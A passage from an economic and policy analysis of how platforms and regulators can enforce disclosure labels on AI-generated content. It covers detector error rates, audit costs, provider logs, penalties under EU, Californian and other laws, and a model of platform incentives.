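*f* ≤ *r* × *t* / ((1 − *r*) × *L*)

The table assumes that *t* is 0.9. The values of *L* are judgements, and courts don't attach exact numbers to standards of proof.

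| Consequence | *L* | Share of flags that must be right | Highest *f* if 10% are AI-made | Highest *f* if 1% are AI-made | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional label | 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.9% | More likely than not |
| Reduced reach | 5 | 83% | 2% | 0.2% | Strong probability |
| Fine | 20 | 95% | 0.5% | 0.05% | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Accusation of misconduct | 100 | 99% | 0.1% | 0.009% | Near certainty |

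A good classifier on its own can justify a provisional label, at least where AI content is common. Reducing a post's reach requires a stricter threshold, notice to the creator and a quick appeal, because a post restored a week later has already lost most of its value.

A fine should rest on stronger evidence than a classifier score, such as a provider's watermark, a match in the provider's logs or an admission. The authority must also show that the content needed a label, which no classifier can establish. An accusation of misconduct can end a career, so a score should only prompt questions about drafts, file histories and how the person worked. Showing that a classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1% requires testing it on about 3,700 human-made items with no errors, and none of the tests in the earlier table is that large.

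These limits apply to posts that an enforcer checks without prior suspicion. If the enforcer already has good reason to think an account posts AI videos, *r* might be 50% instead of 1%, and a flag from the same classifier would be right 99% of the time.

YouTube roughly matches the consequence to the strength of the evidence. Since May 2026 it has automatically applied a label when a creator hasn't said whether they used AI and its internal system detects significant photorealistic AI use. According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, the creator can usually remove such a label by changing their answer to "No". They can't remove a label based on C2PA metadata, use of YouTube's own AI tools or a manual review. A label by itself doesn't affect recommendations or eligibility to earn money, as YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* explains. Creators who consistently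 fail to disclose risk losing their videos or their place in the programme that pays them.

When YouTube's internal detector labels a video as AI-generated, letting the creator remove the label protects human creators well, provided they notice it. Dishonest creators can also remove a correct label, but they then have to make a false statement, which is easier to punish than an omission. How well the scheme works depends on the detector's error rates, and Rijsbosch and colleagues note that YouTube gives no details about the detector.

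A removable label also can't deter hiding AI use on its own. Even if YouTube checked every clip and caught 60% of the AI ones, and no creator ever removed a label, the hotel would keep its $50 gain 40% of the time. The rest of the time, it would only get the label it should have added anyway. Hiding would therefore be worth $20 more on average than labelling. The deterrent has to come from the manual reviews and penalties that may follow.

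Rijsbosch and colleagues examined the decisions that Instagram reported to the EU's moderation database and found that it removed or demoted 99.97% of the content in those it tagged as "synthetic media". This doesn't mean that Instagram removes or demotes nearly all AI content, because the database has no filter for labelling decisions. The figures also don't show how many of the decisions rested on a classifier.

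### Whether to use classifiers at all

The case against classifiers is strongest where mistakes do serious harm and evasion is easy, as with student essays. Bloomberg warns of an arms race between detectors and tools that disguise AI writing, which could damage trust between teachers and students with little benefit to education. Detectors also go out of date, as Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who works on deepfake detection, points out in CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025). He adds that people who set out to deceive become very good at hiding their traces.

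Lyu still supports investing in detection, because it can stop people from fooling millions with a few clicks. Without classifiers, human reviewers and tip-offs would be the main ways to catch undisclosed AI content from generators that add no mark and keep no logs. Even a classifier that catches only 28% of AI images can help reviewers decide what to look at first, as long as they don't treat its flags as findings.

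The better text detectors can support more than that, but only while their error rates remain stable. With tuned thresholds, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 0.25% of the novel excerpts in Jabarian and Imas's test. A later version, at its default setting, flagged 10% of the human-written fiction in Epoch AI's test. Both the software and the passages differed, so it is unclear which caused the increase, but a platform that had relied on the first figure could have accused 40 times as many novelists as it expected. Jabarian and Imas want platforms to undergo regular public audits, similar to stress tests for banks, and to reset their thresholds according to the results.

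## What checking costs and where to aim it

The hotel has a 6% chance of being caught if the platform checks one unlabelled clip in ten. Whether a platform can afford that depends on its budget, how many posts it receives and how much human work each flag creates.

### The stages of a check

A check has up to five stages. Software first looks for a mark. If it finds none, a classifier scores the clip, and a person reviews any clip that scores above the threshold. If the platform then penalises the hotel, the hotel may appeal, and someone has to examine evidence such as the original footage. An authority that wants to impose a fine must also prove that AI made the clip and that the law required a label.

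Published costs for these stages are scarce. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared AI models with human reviewers at screening videos for content that advertisers want to avoid. It calculated the cost of human review as time multiplied by an hourly wage, and every model cost much less. The small models cost less than the large ones and were no less accurate. But recognising AI-generated video is a different task, and a cheap reviewer that often gets it wrong creates more appeals.

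The costs below are assumptions, meant only to show how the stages compare.

| Stage | Assumed cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a mark | Under $0.0001 | Computing |
| Running a classifier | $0.001 | Computing |
| Human review | $1 | 3 minutes at $20 an hour |
| Appeal | $10 | 30 minutes at $20 an hour |
| Legal proof | $5,000 | 50 hours at $100 an hour |

### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a platform receives a million unlabelled posts a day, of which 10% are AI-made. Its classifier catches 60% of the AI-made posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. For every 1,000 posts the platform checks, it gets 60 correct flags and 9 wrong ones. Running the classifier on those 1,000 posts costs $1 and having people review the 69 flags costs $69, so each check costs 7 cents on average. A budget of $7,000 a day pays for 100,000 checks, which is 10% of the posts, so *a* = 10%.

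The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, assuming that reviewers confirm every correct flag and reject every wrong one. The last column gives the sanction that would deter the hotel from hiding its AI use for a $50 gain.

| Change | Cost per check | *a* | *p* | Minimum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.07 | 10% | 6% | $833 |
| Ten times as many posts | $0.07 | 1% | 0.6% | $8,333 |
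| Reviews take 15 minutes | $0.35 | 2.0% | 1.2% | $4,119 |
| A tenth of penalised creators appeal | $0.13 | 5.4% | 3.2% | $1,548 |
| Half of unlabelled posts are AI-made | $0.31 | 2.3% | 1.4% | $3,643 |

Human work accounts for nearly all of the cost, so cheaper computing would hardly raise the checking rate. The last row is the most worrying because when more people hide their AI use, reviewers have more flags to confirm, the same budget covers fewer posts, and each person who hides is less likely to be caught. A platform that falls behind may find it hard to catch up.

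If all of Rednote's 9 million daily posts were unlabelled and the other assumptions held, checking every post would produce 621,000 flags a day, enough to occupy about 3,900 reviewers for eight hours each. Rednote says it has a "huge human reviewer group". *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* puts video uploads across the Chinese internet at more than 130 million a day. On the same assumptions, checking them all would take about 56,000 reviewers.

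Legal proof costs far more, at $5,000 a case. One case would use most of the platform's daily budget, so authorities can take only a tiny number of creators to court.

### Random checks

Checking every post would cost the platform $70,000 a day, and a sanction of $83 would then be enough to deter the hotel. Checking a random tenth of posts would cost $7,000 a day, and a sanction of $833 would deter the hotel equally well. The platform can save money this way because the hotel responds to the risk of a check, whether or not one takes place.

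This works only if the hotel can't predict the checks. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with fewer inspections than time periods, facing someone who can count them. Once the inspections run out, that person breaks the rule freely. Suppose a platform can audit the hotel once in two weeks, and the hotel would lose as much by getting caught as it would gain from a successful violation. If the platform always audited in the first week, the hotel would hide its AI use in the second. The platform's best strategy is to audit in the first week with a probability of one third and otherwise in the second. Platforms have an advantage over inspectors who visit in person, because a creator can't see which posts the platform has checked.

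A platform can randomly check some users' posts more often than others'. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI users, 700 would gain $10 by hiding their AI use, 250 would gain $100 and 50 would gain $5,000. If the platform checks 10% of everyone's posts and the sanction is $833, only the first group labels. But checking 2% of that group's posts is enough to deter it from hiding, and checking 20% deters the second group. No checking rate would deter the last 50 people at this sanction, because even a certain loss of $833 is less than $5,000. If the platform doesn't check them, it checks only 6.4% of all posts and raises compliance from 70% to 95%. It can't observe each user's gain from hiding directly, but audience size and advertising spending are reasonable proxies.

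### Watching past offenders

When a law or a platform's own rules cap the penalty, even frequent checking may not deter people. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) suggests getting around this by inspecting past offenders more often and letting them earn their way back to lighter inspection. Harrington was trying to explain why, as *Regulatory dealing* describes it, firms complied much of the time even though the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance.

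Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea on 114 students. Students in the lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars. In the strict group, the chance was 50% and the fine was 300. Students moved from the lenient group to the strict one if an inspection found a violation.

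In one version, complying cost 200 per round. The expected fine in the strict group was only 150, so a student who thought about one round at a time would violate. But a student in the strict group who was inspected and found complying had a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group, where violating cost an average of 10. Over the long run, complying in the strict group and violating in the lenient one cost about 68 per round, whereas a student who always violated ended up in the strict group and paid 150. The prospect of lighter inspection therefore made compliance in the strict group worthwhile, even though the expected fine alone was too low.

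The students responded to the chance of return, but less sharply than the theory predicts. In the strict group, they violated 37% of the time when the chance of return was 90% (the theory predicted 0%) and 49% of the time when it was 10% (the theory predicted 100%). In the lenient group, they violated 89% of the time when the chance of return was 90%. Harrington's scheme gets some compliance from people who would otherwise never comply, but mostly while they are under closer inspection.

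There is less evidence from real regulators. Cason and Gangadharan cite two studies. In one, American pulp and paper mills faced more frequent inspections for one or two quarters after a violation. In the other, inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites slightly reduced later violations. Raymond (1999), in a reconsideration also titled *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objected that Harrington's results depend on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their costs. That objection matters here because creators' gains from hiding range from nothing to thousands of dollars.

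In Harrington's model an inspection always shows whether a firm complied, but an AI classifier can miss violations. If its sensitivity were 60%, the hotel could hide its AI use and still pass 40% of checks. Requiring three clean checks before an account leaves the watch list would mostly solve this. If errors are independent and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of human work, the hotel would pass all three checks only 6% of the time, while a human creator would pass them 97% of the time.

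There must also be a way off the list. Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes mistake compliant firms for violators, a permanent list eventually includes every firm. A human creator who posts daily and has every post checked has a 97% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once within a year.

When a platform catches someone, it can also check their earlier posts. In a tax experiment that Cason and Gangadharan describe, auditing people's earlier returns after catching them produced more compliance than auditing their later ones, because people who knew they would face extra audits could comply until those ended. Platforms can check old posts because they are usually still online, whereas regulators can't recheck last year's factory emissions. Suppose the hotel hides its AI use in 20 clips and the platform checks all 20 whenever it catches one. If the classifier's misses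 are independent, the expected number of penalties rises from 1.2 to 8.7, and the minimum sanction per clip falls from $833 to about $115. Checking earlier posts doesn't help with people who post once or who open a new account for each clip.

### Why some violations persist

All of these calculations assume that the platform sets a checking rate and keeps it. But a platform that finds few violations may spend its money elsewhere. Economists study this with the inspection game, in which inspectors and potential violators respond to each other. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, explain why the game has no equilibrium with full compliance. If everyone complies, inspecting is a waste of money, so inspectors stop. Once inspections stop, people can break the rule without being penalized, so they start again. In the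 only equilibrium, inspectors choose at random whether to inspect, and potential violators choose at random whether to comply.

Suppose a thorough check costs a platform $3, the platform values each catch at $50, and checks have a sensitivity of 60%. If a share *x* of unlabelled posts hides AI use, a check is worth *x* × 0.6 × $50, or $30*x*, on average, which exceeds its cost only when *x* is above 10%. The platform checks more when hiding is above that level, which reduces hiding, and checks less when it is below, which lets hiding increase. For a creator with the hotel's $50 gain and a sanction of $833, this process balances when the platform checks 10% of unlabelled posts.

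Doubling the sanction to $1,667 doesn't change *x*. The platform saves money because it now needs to check only 5% of posts to keep creators indifferent between disclosing and hiding AI use. But 10% of unlabelled posts still involve undisclosed AI use. Only cheaper checks, better detection or a higher value for each violation caught would reduce that share.

A platform has little incentive to catch undisclosed AI use if exposing it reduces engagement, as in Wu and colleagues' model. Rednote's situation is closer to the opposite. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* attributes Rednote's unusually active policing to a business that depends on contact between people, which automated accounts threaten.

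An inspector can break the cycle by committing in advance to a random schedule. Von Stengel shows that the other side then obeys for as long as inspections remain. A law could create this kind of commitment by requiring platforms to check a fixed share of posts regardless of what earlier checks found. Platforms would then have to keep paying for checks that find almost nothing, which they are unlikely to do voluntarily.

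Ishikawa and Fontanari also question whether penalties are irrelevant. In their simulations, people copy others who are doing better, and random fluctuations can eliminate violations completely. This is more likely when penalties are either high or barely above the gain from violating than when they are in between. Penalties become irrelevant again when inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, as they are on a large platform. But creators seldom see what others gained or lost by hiding AI use, so a model based on copying may describe them poorly.

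### Records that someone else keeps

Inspection is expensive partly because the inspector often has only the post to examine. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, showed how much an independent record can help. They thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers and left the other half unaudited. The following year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

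The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters affected how much self-reported income people declared, but had no effect on third-party-reported income. Because third parties report most income in Denmark, overall evasion was modest.

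An employer's report raises *p* to nearly 1 without an inspection, because a false tax return contradicts a record the authority already has. The experiment randomised audits and letters but not third-party reporting, so some of the gap between the two kinds of income may come from differences between the people who earn them. But the gap is so large that third-party reporting probably explains most of it.

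A provider's log could be used to check for AI content, much as an employer's report is used to check wages. If the provider of the hotel's video generator kept a fingerprint of every output, and the platform could match 95% of posted clips to it, the sanction needed to deter the hotel would fall from $833 to $53.

China's rules come closest to this arrangement. The central government's Measures require providers to keep logs for six months when output has no visible label, and also require the file's metadata to contain the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. An investigator can use that metadata to go straight to the right provider, but if someone has removed it, the investigator has to guess which provider to ask and then search by content.

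The Measures direct providers to share more information about labels, but don't require providers to report each output to platforms or authorities the way Danish employers report wages. They also don't specify what the logs must contain. The retention period is short, so if the hotel generated its clip in January, posted it in June and received its first complaint in August, the provider could already have deleted the record. If nobody consults the logs until a complaint arrives, they will help prove individual cases but won't raise *p* for everyone.

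Susser and colleagues note that when people use AI tools to make content for other sites, AI providers have little motivation to produce evidence that their tools were involved. Customers who want to hide their AI use would also prefer a provider that keeps no logs.

The biggest gap comes from models that people run on their own computers. If the sanction is $100, a hotel using a logged generator would expect to lose $95 and gain $50 by hiding, so it labels. With a local model and a 6% chance of being caught, it would expect to lose $6 for the same gain, so it will switch if doing so costs less than $44 per clip. Most employees can't switch to an employer that doesn't report wages, but anyone with suitable hardware can download a model. Overseas services leave a similar gap in China. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 omits visible watermarks by default for customers abroad, and Chinese users can reach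 it through a VPN.

Logging also puts privacy at risk, because a record of everything people generate would include private, political and embarrassing material. Susser and colleagues describe a related risk from watermarks that identify the user's account. Anyone with access to the matching records could use such a watermark to trace an anonymous satirist. These watermarks are practical for video but much less so for text.

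Enforcing labelling rules doesn't require most of this information. The platform already knows which account posted the clip, so it only has to learn whether a given system made the clip. A provider could store fingerprints without names or prompts and answer yes or no. That would fit the European Commission's view that detection should not involve processing information about the creator, but it would be less useful for finding the person behind a throwaway account.

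### Tips, insiders and complaints

Tips from people who know something about a post can make checks much more productive. Say a thorough investigation costs $50 and exposes 60% of the posts that hide AI use. If 1% of all posts hide it, investigating posts at random costs about $8,333 per catch. If half of tips are right, investigating only the posts they identify costs about $167 per catch.

The best informants know something that isn't visible in the file. Guests who arrive at the hotel know how big the pool is. An employee may have the prompts, the project files or the invoice for the video generator. Insiders matter even more for text in the EU, where the duty to label depends on whether an editor really reviewed an article, which outsiders can rarely find out. A stranger who reports a picture because it "looks like AI" may be no more accurate than a classifier, and a rival may deliberately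 send false tips. A platform can track who reports accurately and give their tips priority.

Investigating after harm has occurred focuses effort on the most serious cases. A fake that costs someone $100,000 is far more likely to prompt a complaint, and to justify $5,000 of legal work, than an unlabelled holiday picture. This approach therefore raises *p* where the gain is largest, and does so better than random checks. But the money may already be gone, and a fraudster who used a false identity may be impossible to find. Complaints also miss cases where nobody realises the content was fake, or where each of a million viewers is only slightly misled.

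### Measuring a whole platform

Susser and colleagues compare measuring a platform's AI content to testing wastewater, which shows how far a disease has spread in a community without testing individuals. A music streaming service, for example, could publish the share of watermarked AI songs in each genre or in each pool of money it divides among artists.

Errors that would be unacceptable in an individual case matter much less here, because anyone who knows the error rates can correct for them. The share of unlabelled posts that hide AI use is

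(share flagged − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Suppose a platform runs the classifier from the budget example on 10,000 randomly chosen unlabelled posts, and the classifier flags 690 of them, or 6.9%. The estimated share of unlabelled posts that are AI-generated is (0.069 − 0.01)/(0.6 − 0.01), or 10%, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. At $0.001 per post, the sample costs $10. If the platform also has three labelled AI posts for every ten unlabelled posts, about one of which is AI-generated, then about 75% of its AI content carries a label.

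The margin of error accounts only for chance in which items were sampled. If new generators had reduced the classifier's sensitivity to 40% without anyone noticing, the true share would be 15%. Susser and colleagues point out that watermarks have an advantage here because the provider controls both how the mark is added and how the detector reads it. But watermarks can't reveal content from models that don't add them. Susser and colleagues expect such content to be a small part of the total if the major providers all take part. That is less likely to be true of undisclosed content, because people who want to hide their AI use have a reason to choose models that don't add watermarks.

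The measurement also requires a representative sample, which usually only the platform can provide, because outside researchers see personalised feeds. A platform whose results might look bad could refuse access or choose a favourable sample, so a regulator would need the power to draw its own.

If the platform only counts AI content, the hotel's expected penalty is zero whether the published share is 1% or 50%. Its guests may become more suspicious of every hotel video, including those from hotels that filmed their real pools.

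Measurement can still show where to check. If 30% of unlabelled travel advertisements were made with AI but only 2% of unlabelled recipes were, reviewers should spend more time on travel. Travel advertisers would then have a reason to remove watermarks, which would make later measurements too low. A platform can limit this by using watermark counts only to choose categories and relying on logs, tips and human review to judge individual posts. It should also keep checking some recipes at random, because otherwise their creators could hide AI use without risk and the platform wouldn't notice if they did.

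## How large penalties can be and what form they take

A platform that can afford to catch only 6% of hidden AI use could, in theory, compensate with larger penalties. At that rate, it would take a penalty of $833 to deter the hotel and about $1.7 million to deter a $100,000 fraud. The EU allows fines well above both amounts, but only against large companies. Most people who post AI content are more likely to face a penalty from a platform, which may not want to impose one.

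### What the laws allow

The lowest detection probability that can deter someone is *G*/*S*. The table gives this probability for two cases, with one euro counted as one dollar. In the first, an AI provider with a turnover of $10 billion would save $3 million a year by not marking its output. In the second, a freelance designer with a turnover of $40,000 would gain $200 by leaving the label off one advertisement with a realistic AI-generated actor.

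| Law | Maximum sanction | Lowest *p*, provider | Lowest *p*, designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for smaller firms) | 1% | 17% |
| California AI Transparency Act | $5,000 per violation; each day is a separate violation | Even 100% is too low | Not covered |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Even 100% is too low | Not covered |
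| New York, synthetic performer law | $1,000 for a first violation, $5,000 for later ones | Not covered | 20% |
| China, labelling Measures | No amount of their own; other laws apply | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| India, amended IT Rules | No fine; a platform can lose its legal protection against claims over users' posts | Not fixed | Not fixed |

Under the EU AI Act's *Chapter XII*, the provider faces a maximum fine of $300 million, a hundred times what it saves. According to *EU AI Act penalties enforcement*, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover per day where it is the supervisor. That would be about $1.4 million a day for this provider.

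The designer's maximum is $1,200. The lower of the two caps applies to small and medium-sized firms and, since the 2026 amendments, to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps.

This lower cap may not deter people whose income depends on views. In the TikTok data described earlier, labelled posts got about 7% less engagement. If income follows engagement, a creator who earns $40,000 a year without labels would lose $2,800 by labelling everything, more than twice the maximum fine. An authority that treats the year's posts as one infringement couldn't deter this creator with a fine even if it were certain to catch them. It would have to fine them repeatedly or use the non-monetary measures that the Act lets member states create.

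California has the opposite problem because its penalty doesn't grow with the size of the company. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)* describes a penalty of $5,000 a day. Over a year that adds up to about $1.8 million, which is less than the provider saves by not complying. The total would be much larger if a court counted each unmarked image as a violation.

Under California law, a company can also lose its licence to use an AI system. The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the system's hidden disclosure, according to Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*. If the licensee keeps using the system, public enforcers can seek a court order against it, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. A company whose product depends on the system could lose far more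 from this than from a fine.

### What limits severity

A fine can deter people only up to the amount they can pay. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause have too little reason to avoid causing it. For fines, *S* in the compliance condition is therefore the smaller of the official penalty and what the authority can collect. If the courts can collect only $5,000 from a fraudster, no fine can outweigh a $100,000 gain, although prison might.

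The authority also has to identify the fraudster behind each fake it detects. If it can do so only one time in twenty, the sanction needed to deter the $100,000 fraud rises from $1.7 million to $33 million.

Courts require penalties to be proportionate, even when the offender could pay more. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was legal, and so was taking it abroad, but the government sought to keep all of it. The US Supreme Court held that this would be grossly disproportional to a reporting offence. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice similarly rejected a Hungarian fine of 60% of undeclared cash. Someone who doesn't label a harmless AI video has also failed to report something legal, so courts would probably object to a fine of thousands of times the creator's gain, even if a low detection rate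 made it necessary for deterrence.

The EU AI Act requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Authorities have to consider, among other things, the damage, the number of people affected, the firm's size, whether it acted intentionally and what it gained. They will therefore rarely impose the maximum penalty for a first missing label, so the percentages in the table are optimistic.

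James Andreoni described a third limit in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991). Judges and juries want more certainty before they impose a heavier penalty, so raising *S* lowers the chance that they will impose it. Suppose a platform's reviewers uphold every correct flag when the sanction is $833, which gives the hotel an expected loss of $50. If the sanction rises tenfold and reviewers uphold only a fifth of correct flags, the expected loss doubles to $100. If they uphold only one in twenty, it falls to $25, and the larger sanction deters less than the original.

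Reviewers have less reason to hesitate to impose a large penalty over a match in the provider's logs than over a classifier score, so large penalties need better evidence and can't simply substitute for it.

### Penalties tied to harm

Another drawback of a very high penalty for every missing label is that someone who had already left a label off would risk little more by committing fraud. The law could instead set a small penalty for the omission and a much larger one if the unlabelled content harms someone. For example, a court could treat the missing label as an aggravating factor in a fraud case or award higher damages for defamation.

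This arrangement avoids several of the limits above. Victims have a reason to complain, which raises *p* without random checks. If half of the victims of $100,000 frauds complain and investigators find the person responsible in half of those cases, *p* is 25% and the necessary sanction falls to $400,000. The court has to establish the fraud anyway, so nobody pays the large penalty just because a classifier made a mistake. Proportionality is also less of a problem when the penalty is tied to the damage.

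Italy's 2025 AI law sets a prison sentence of one to five years for harming someone by spreading images, videos or voices generated or altered with AI without that person's consent, if the content could mislead people into thinking it is genuine. A satirist could presumably reduce the risk of prosecution by adding a clear label.

Penalties linked to harm give satirists, campaigners and advertisers a reason to label their content, which keeps some of its value with a label. Fraudsters won't label theirs, because a labelled fake is worthless to them. A harsher sentence can only persuade them to give up the fraud. Harm-linked penalties also do little about a hotel's misleading AI-generated picture of its pool, because each guest is only slightly disappointed and few would sue.

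### Penalties that platforms impose

Many users who post AI content for fun are exempt from the EU's labelling duty, and authorities are unlikely to spend $5,000 proving a case against most of the others. Platforms can reduce a post's reach, stop paying its creator or close the account, all without going to court.

These penalties can be large compared with the gain. The TikTok accounts described earlier averaged about 105,000 views per post, worth $105 at $1 per 1,000 views, and a label would cost them about $7. If 80% of those views come from recommendations, losing recommendations from the start costs the creator $84 per post, so an 8% chance of detection is enough. But Shavell's problem applies to platforms too, because a platform can't take more than the account is worth, and a deceiver can open a new account for each fake.

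Until recently, Meta told users only that there "may be penalties" for missing labels, and it didn't require labels on still images. In August 2026, Instagram announced that it would demote AI-generated influencers whose accounts weren't clearly labelled, but the change didn't affect other AI content (Bell, 2026, *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*).

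On 2 December 2026 Meta extended this approach to all realistic AI images, video and audio on Instagram and Facebook. Meta requires a label when viewers could reasonably mistake the content for a real image or recording (EconoTimes, *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content*, 2026). Clearly stylised work and minimal edits are exempt. When Meta detects an unlabelled post that needs a label, it can exclude the post from recommendations, which may limit its audience to the account's existing followers. The label itself doesn't reduce reach.

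Meta notifies the creator, who can regain recommendations by disclosing AI use or successfully requesting a review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Creators who repeatedly fail to label AI content face restrictions on their whole profile or Page (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*).

It is uncertain whether Meta will enforce this effectively. Harrison Dupré notes that its platforms are full of realistic AI content, including fake veterans and faith healers, and that some Meta staff have called its move to automated moderation a "mess". Meta disputes that, but accepts that its detection makes mistakes. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects that expanding enforcement could produce more false positives.

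### Free correction and waiting to be caught

Meta offers to restore a post's reach if its creator discloses after receiving a notice. In Kaplow and Shavell's (1994) analysis of self-reporting, people come forward before they are found, which saves the authority the cost of finding them. A creator who discloses after Meta's notice saves Meta a review at most.

If correction costs nothing, waiting is the better strategy. Suppose the creator leaves the label off and adds it only when caught. Let *s* be the share of the gain already earned by then, and *D* the loss from the interruption in reach. Labelling from the start is better only if

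*p* × *D* ≥ *G* × (1 − *p*(1 − *s*))

When *D* is zero, this can hold only if Meta is certain to catch the post before anyone sees it. Otherwise Meta's rule, like YouTube's removable labels, can't by itself deter people from hiding AI use.

In practice the interruption costs the creator something, because posts get much of their audience early. With a gain of $7, half of it already earned at detection, and a 6% chance of being caught, *D* would have to be $113, which is more than the whole post earns. With a 60% chance, about $8 would be enough. Meta's rule can therefore work on ordinary creators if its systems scan nearly everything and detect most of the violations, but hardly at all if they catch only 6%.

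The restrictions on repeat offenders matter more. Suppose a creator posts 30 unlabelled AI videos a month and loses recommendations for a month after three detections. At a 6% detection rate, the chance of at least three detections is 27%. A month without recommendations costs 30 × $84, or $2,520, so the expected loss is about $670, compared with a gain of about $210. The threshold of three is an assumption, and the calculation works only if a post still counts towards it after the creator corrects it. If corrected posts don't count, the rule will mainly catch people who ignore Meta's notices.

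One good reason for leniency is that some creators don't know the rule. The EconoTimes article reports that Meta may warn them before publication when it detects signs of AI, so they can correct an honest mistake by adding a label, without harming anyone. But the warning also helps people who want to hide their use of AI. They can edit a file until the warning no longer appears, and then they know the post is fairly safe. This weakens Kaplow and Shavell's mechanism, which depends on people being unsure whether the authority will find them.

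Free correction also has a drawback for human creators. If Meta wrongly flags a photographer's picture, the photographer can wait for a review or falsely label the picture AI-generated. If waiting would cost $21 in lost reach and the label would cost $7, the false label is cheaper. This is defensive labelling after a flag instead of before one, and a quick review would prevent much of it.

Meta could keep allowing a first flag to be corrected without penalty, and restore reach more slowly after later flags. The EU AI Act already makes a similar distinction. When authorities set a fine, they consider whether the company itself reported the violation and, separately, how well it cooperated afterwards.

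### When a platform wants to enforce

Slower restoration would reduce Meta's engagement, as does every other penalty that hides or labels popular AI content. Wu and colleagues model when a profit-seeking platform would accept that loss.

In the model, a handmade post has a value of 1 to viewers and costs the creator *c* to make. An AI post has a value of *v* and costs *δc*, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. Viewers value a labelled AI post at a fraction *φ* of that value. Each creator has a different *φ*, spread evenly between 0 and 1, because some audiences mind AI more than others. The platform keeps a share *m* of the revenue. Its detector is right with probability *β*. If it exposes hidden AI use, viewers reduce the post's value by a further factor *k*, and the creator pays a penalty *P*.

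Each creator picks the most profitable of three options:

| Choice | Creator's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Work by hand | (1 − *m*) − *c* |
| Use AI and label it | (1 − *m*)*φv* − *δc* |
| Use AI and hide it | (1 − *m*)[*β*(*φkv* − *P*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc* |

The production cost is the same for both kinds of AI post, so it drops out of the choice between them. An AI user labels if

*φ* ≥ [(1 − *β*)*v* − *βP*] / [*v*(1 − *βk*)]

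A higher penalty or a more accurate detector lowers this threshold, so more AI users label their content. But those with hostile audiences may go back to working by hand.

The platform earns a share of what viewers value and nothing from the penalty, so it chooses the penalty that leads to the most valuable mix of posts. The next table applies the model's formulas with *k* = 0.8, *m* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.5. Penalties are in the same units as revenue, so a penalty of 0.24 is 24% of the revenue from a handmade post.

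| AI quality (*v*) | Detector accuracy (*β*) | Platform's best penalty | By hand | AI, hidden | AI, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 60% | 0.24 | 54% | 0% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.31 | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| 2 | 60% | 0 | 0% | 77% | 23% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.02 | 32% | 0% | 68% |

A creator with a *φ* of 0.3 has an audience that strongly dislikes AI. When *v* is 1.2, a hidden AI post from this creator is worth 0.65 on average, because the detector often exposes it. The creator may still prefer it because using AI costs less than making the post by hand. The platform prefers the handmade post, which is worth 1, and a penalty makes the creator switch to it. The best penalty raises the platform's revenue by 6% compared with no penalty.

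When *v* is 2, the same creator's hidden AI post is worth 1.09 on average, more than either the handmade post or the labelled AI post, which is worth only 0.6. Forcing everyone to stop hiding AI use would now cost the platform 7% of its revenue, so its best penalty is zero. With these numbers, the best penalty stays at 0.31 until *v* reaches about 1.88, then drops abruptly to zero. Even without a penalty, some creators still label their AI posts because their audiences mind AI less than they mind being deceived.

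At this quality, the platform would earn about 7% more if it had no disclosure rule and relied only on its detector, since viewers wouldn't then punish creators for concealing anything. Wu and colleagues find that a platform adopts a disclosure rule voluntarily only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate.

The last row of the table shows that detector accuracy can determine whether the platform wants to enforce the rule. A 90% accurate detector exposes hidden AI posts so often that the platform prefers to stop them, and a penalty of 0.02 is enough to do so. But the platform earns 7% less than it did with the 60% accurate detector and no penalty. It would therefore enforce the rule if it had a good detector, but it has no financial reason to build one.

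Several simplifications affect how far these results apply. The model gives the detector the same error rate for human and AI work, so at 60% accuracy it wrongly flags 40% of handmade posts. These false flags do no harm in the model because appeals are free and always succeed. If an appeal cost a tenth of a handmade post's revenue, creators who work by hand would lose an average of 4% of their revenue to appeals, and more of them would switch to AI. Actual detectors often make far fewer false accusations, but appealing them isn't free.

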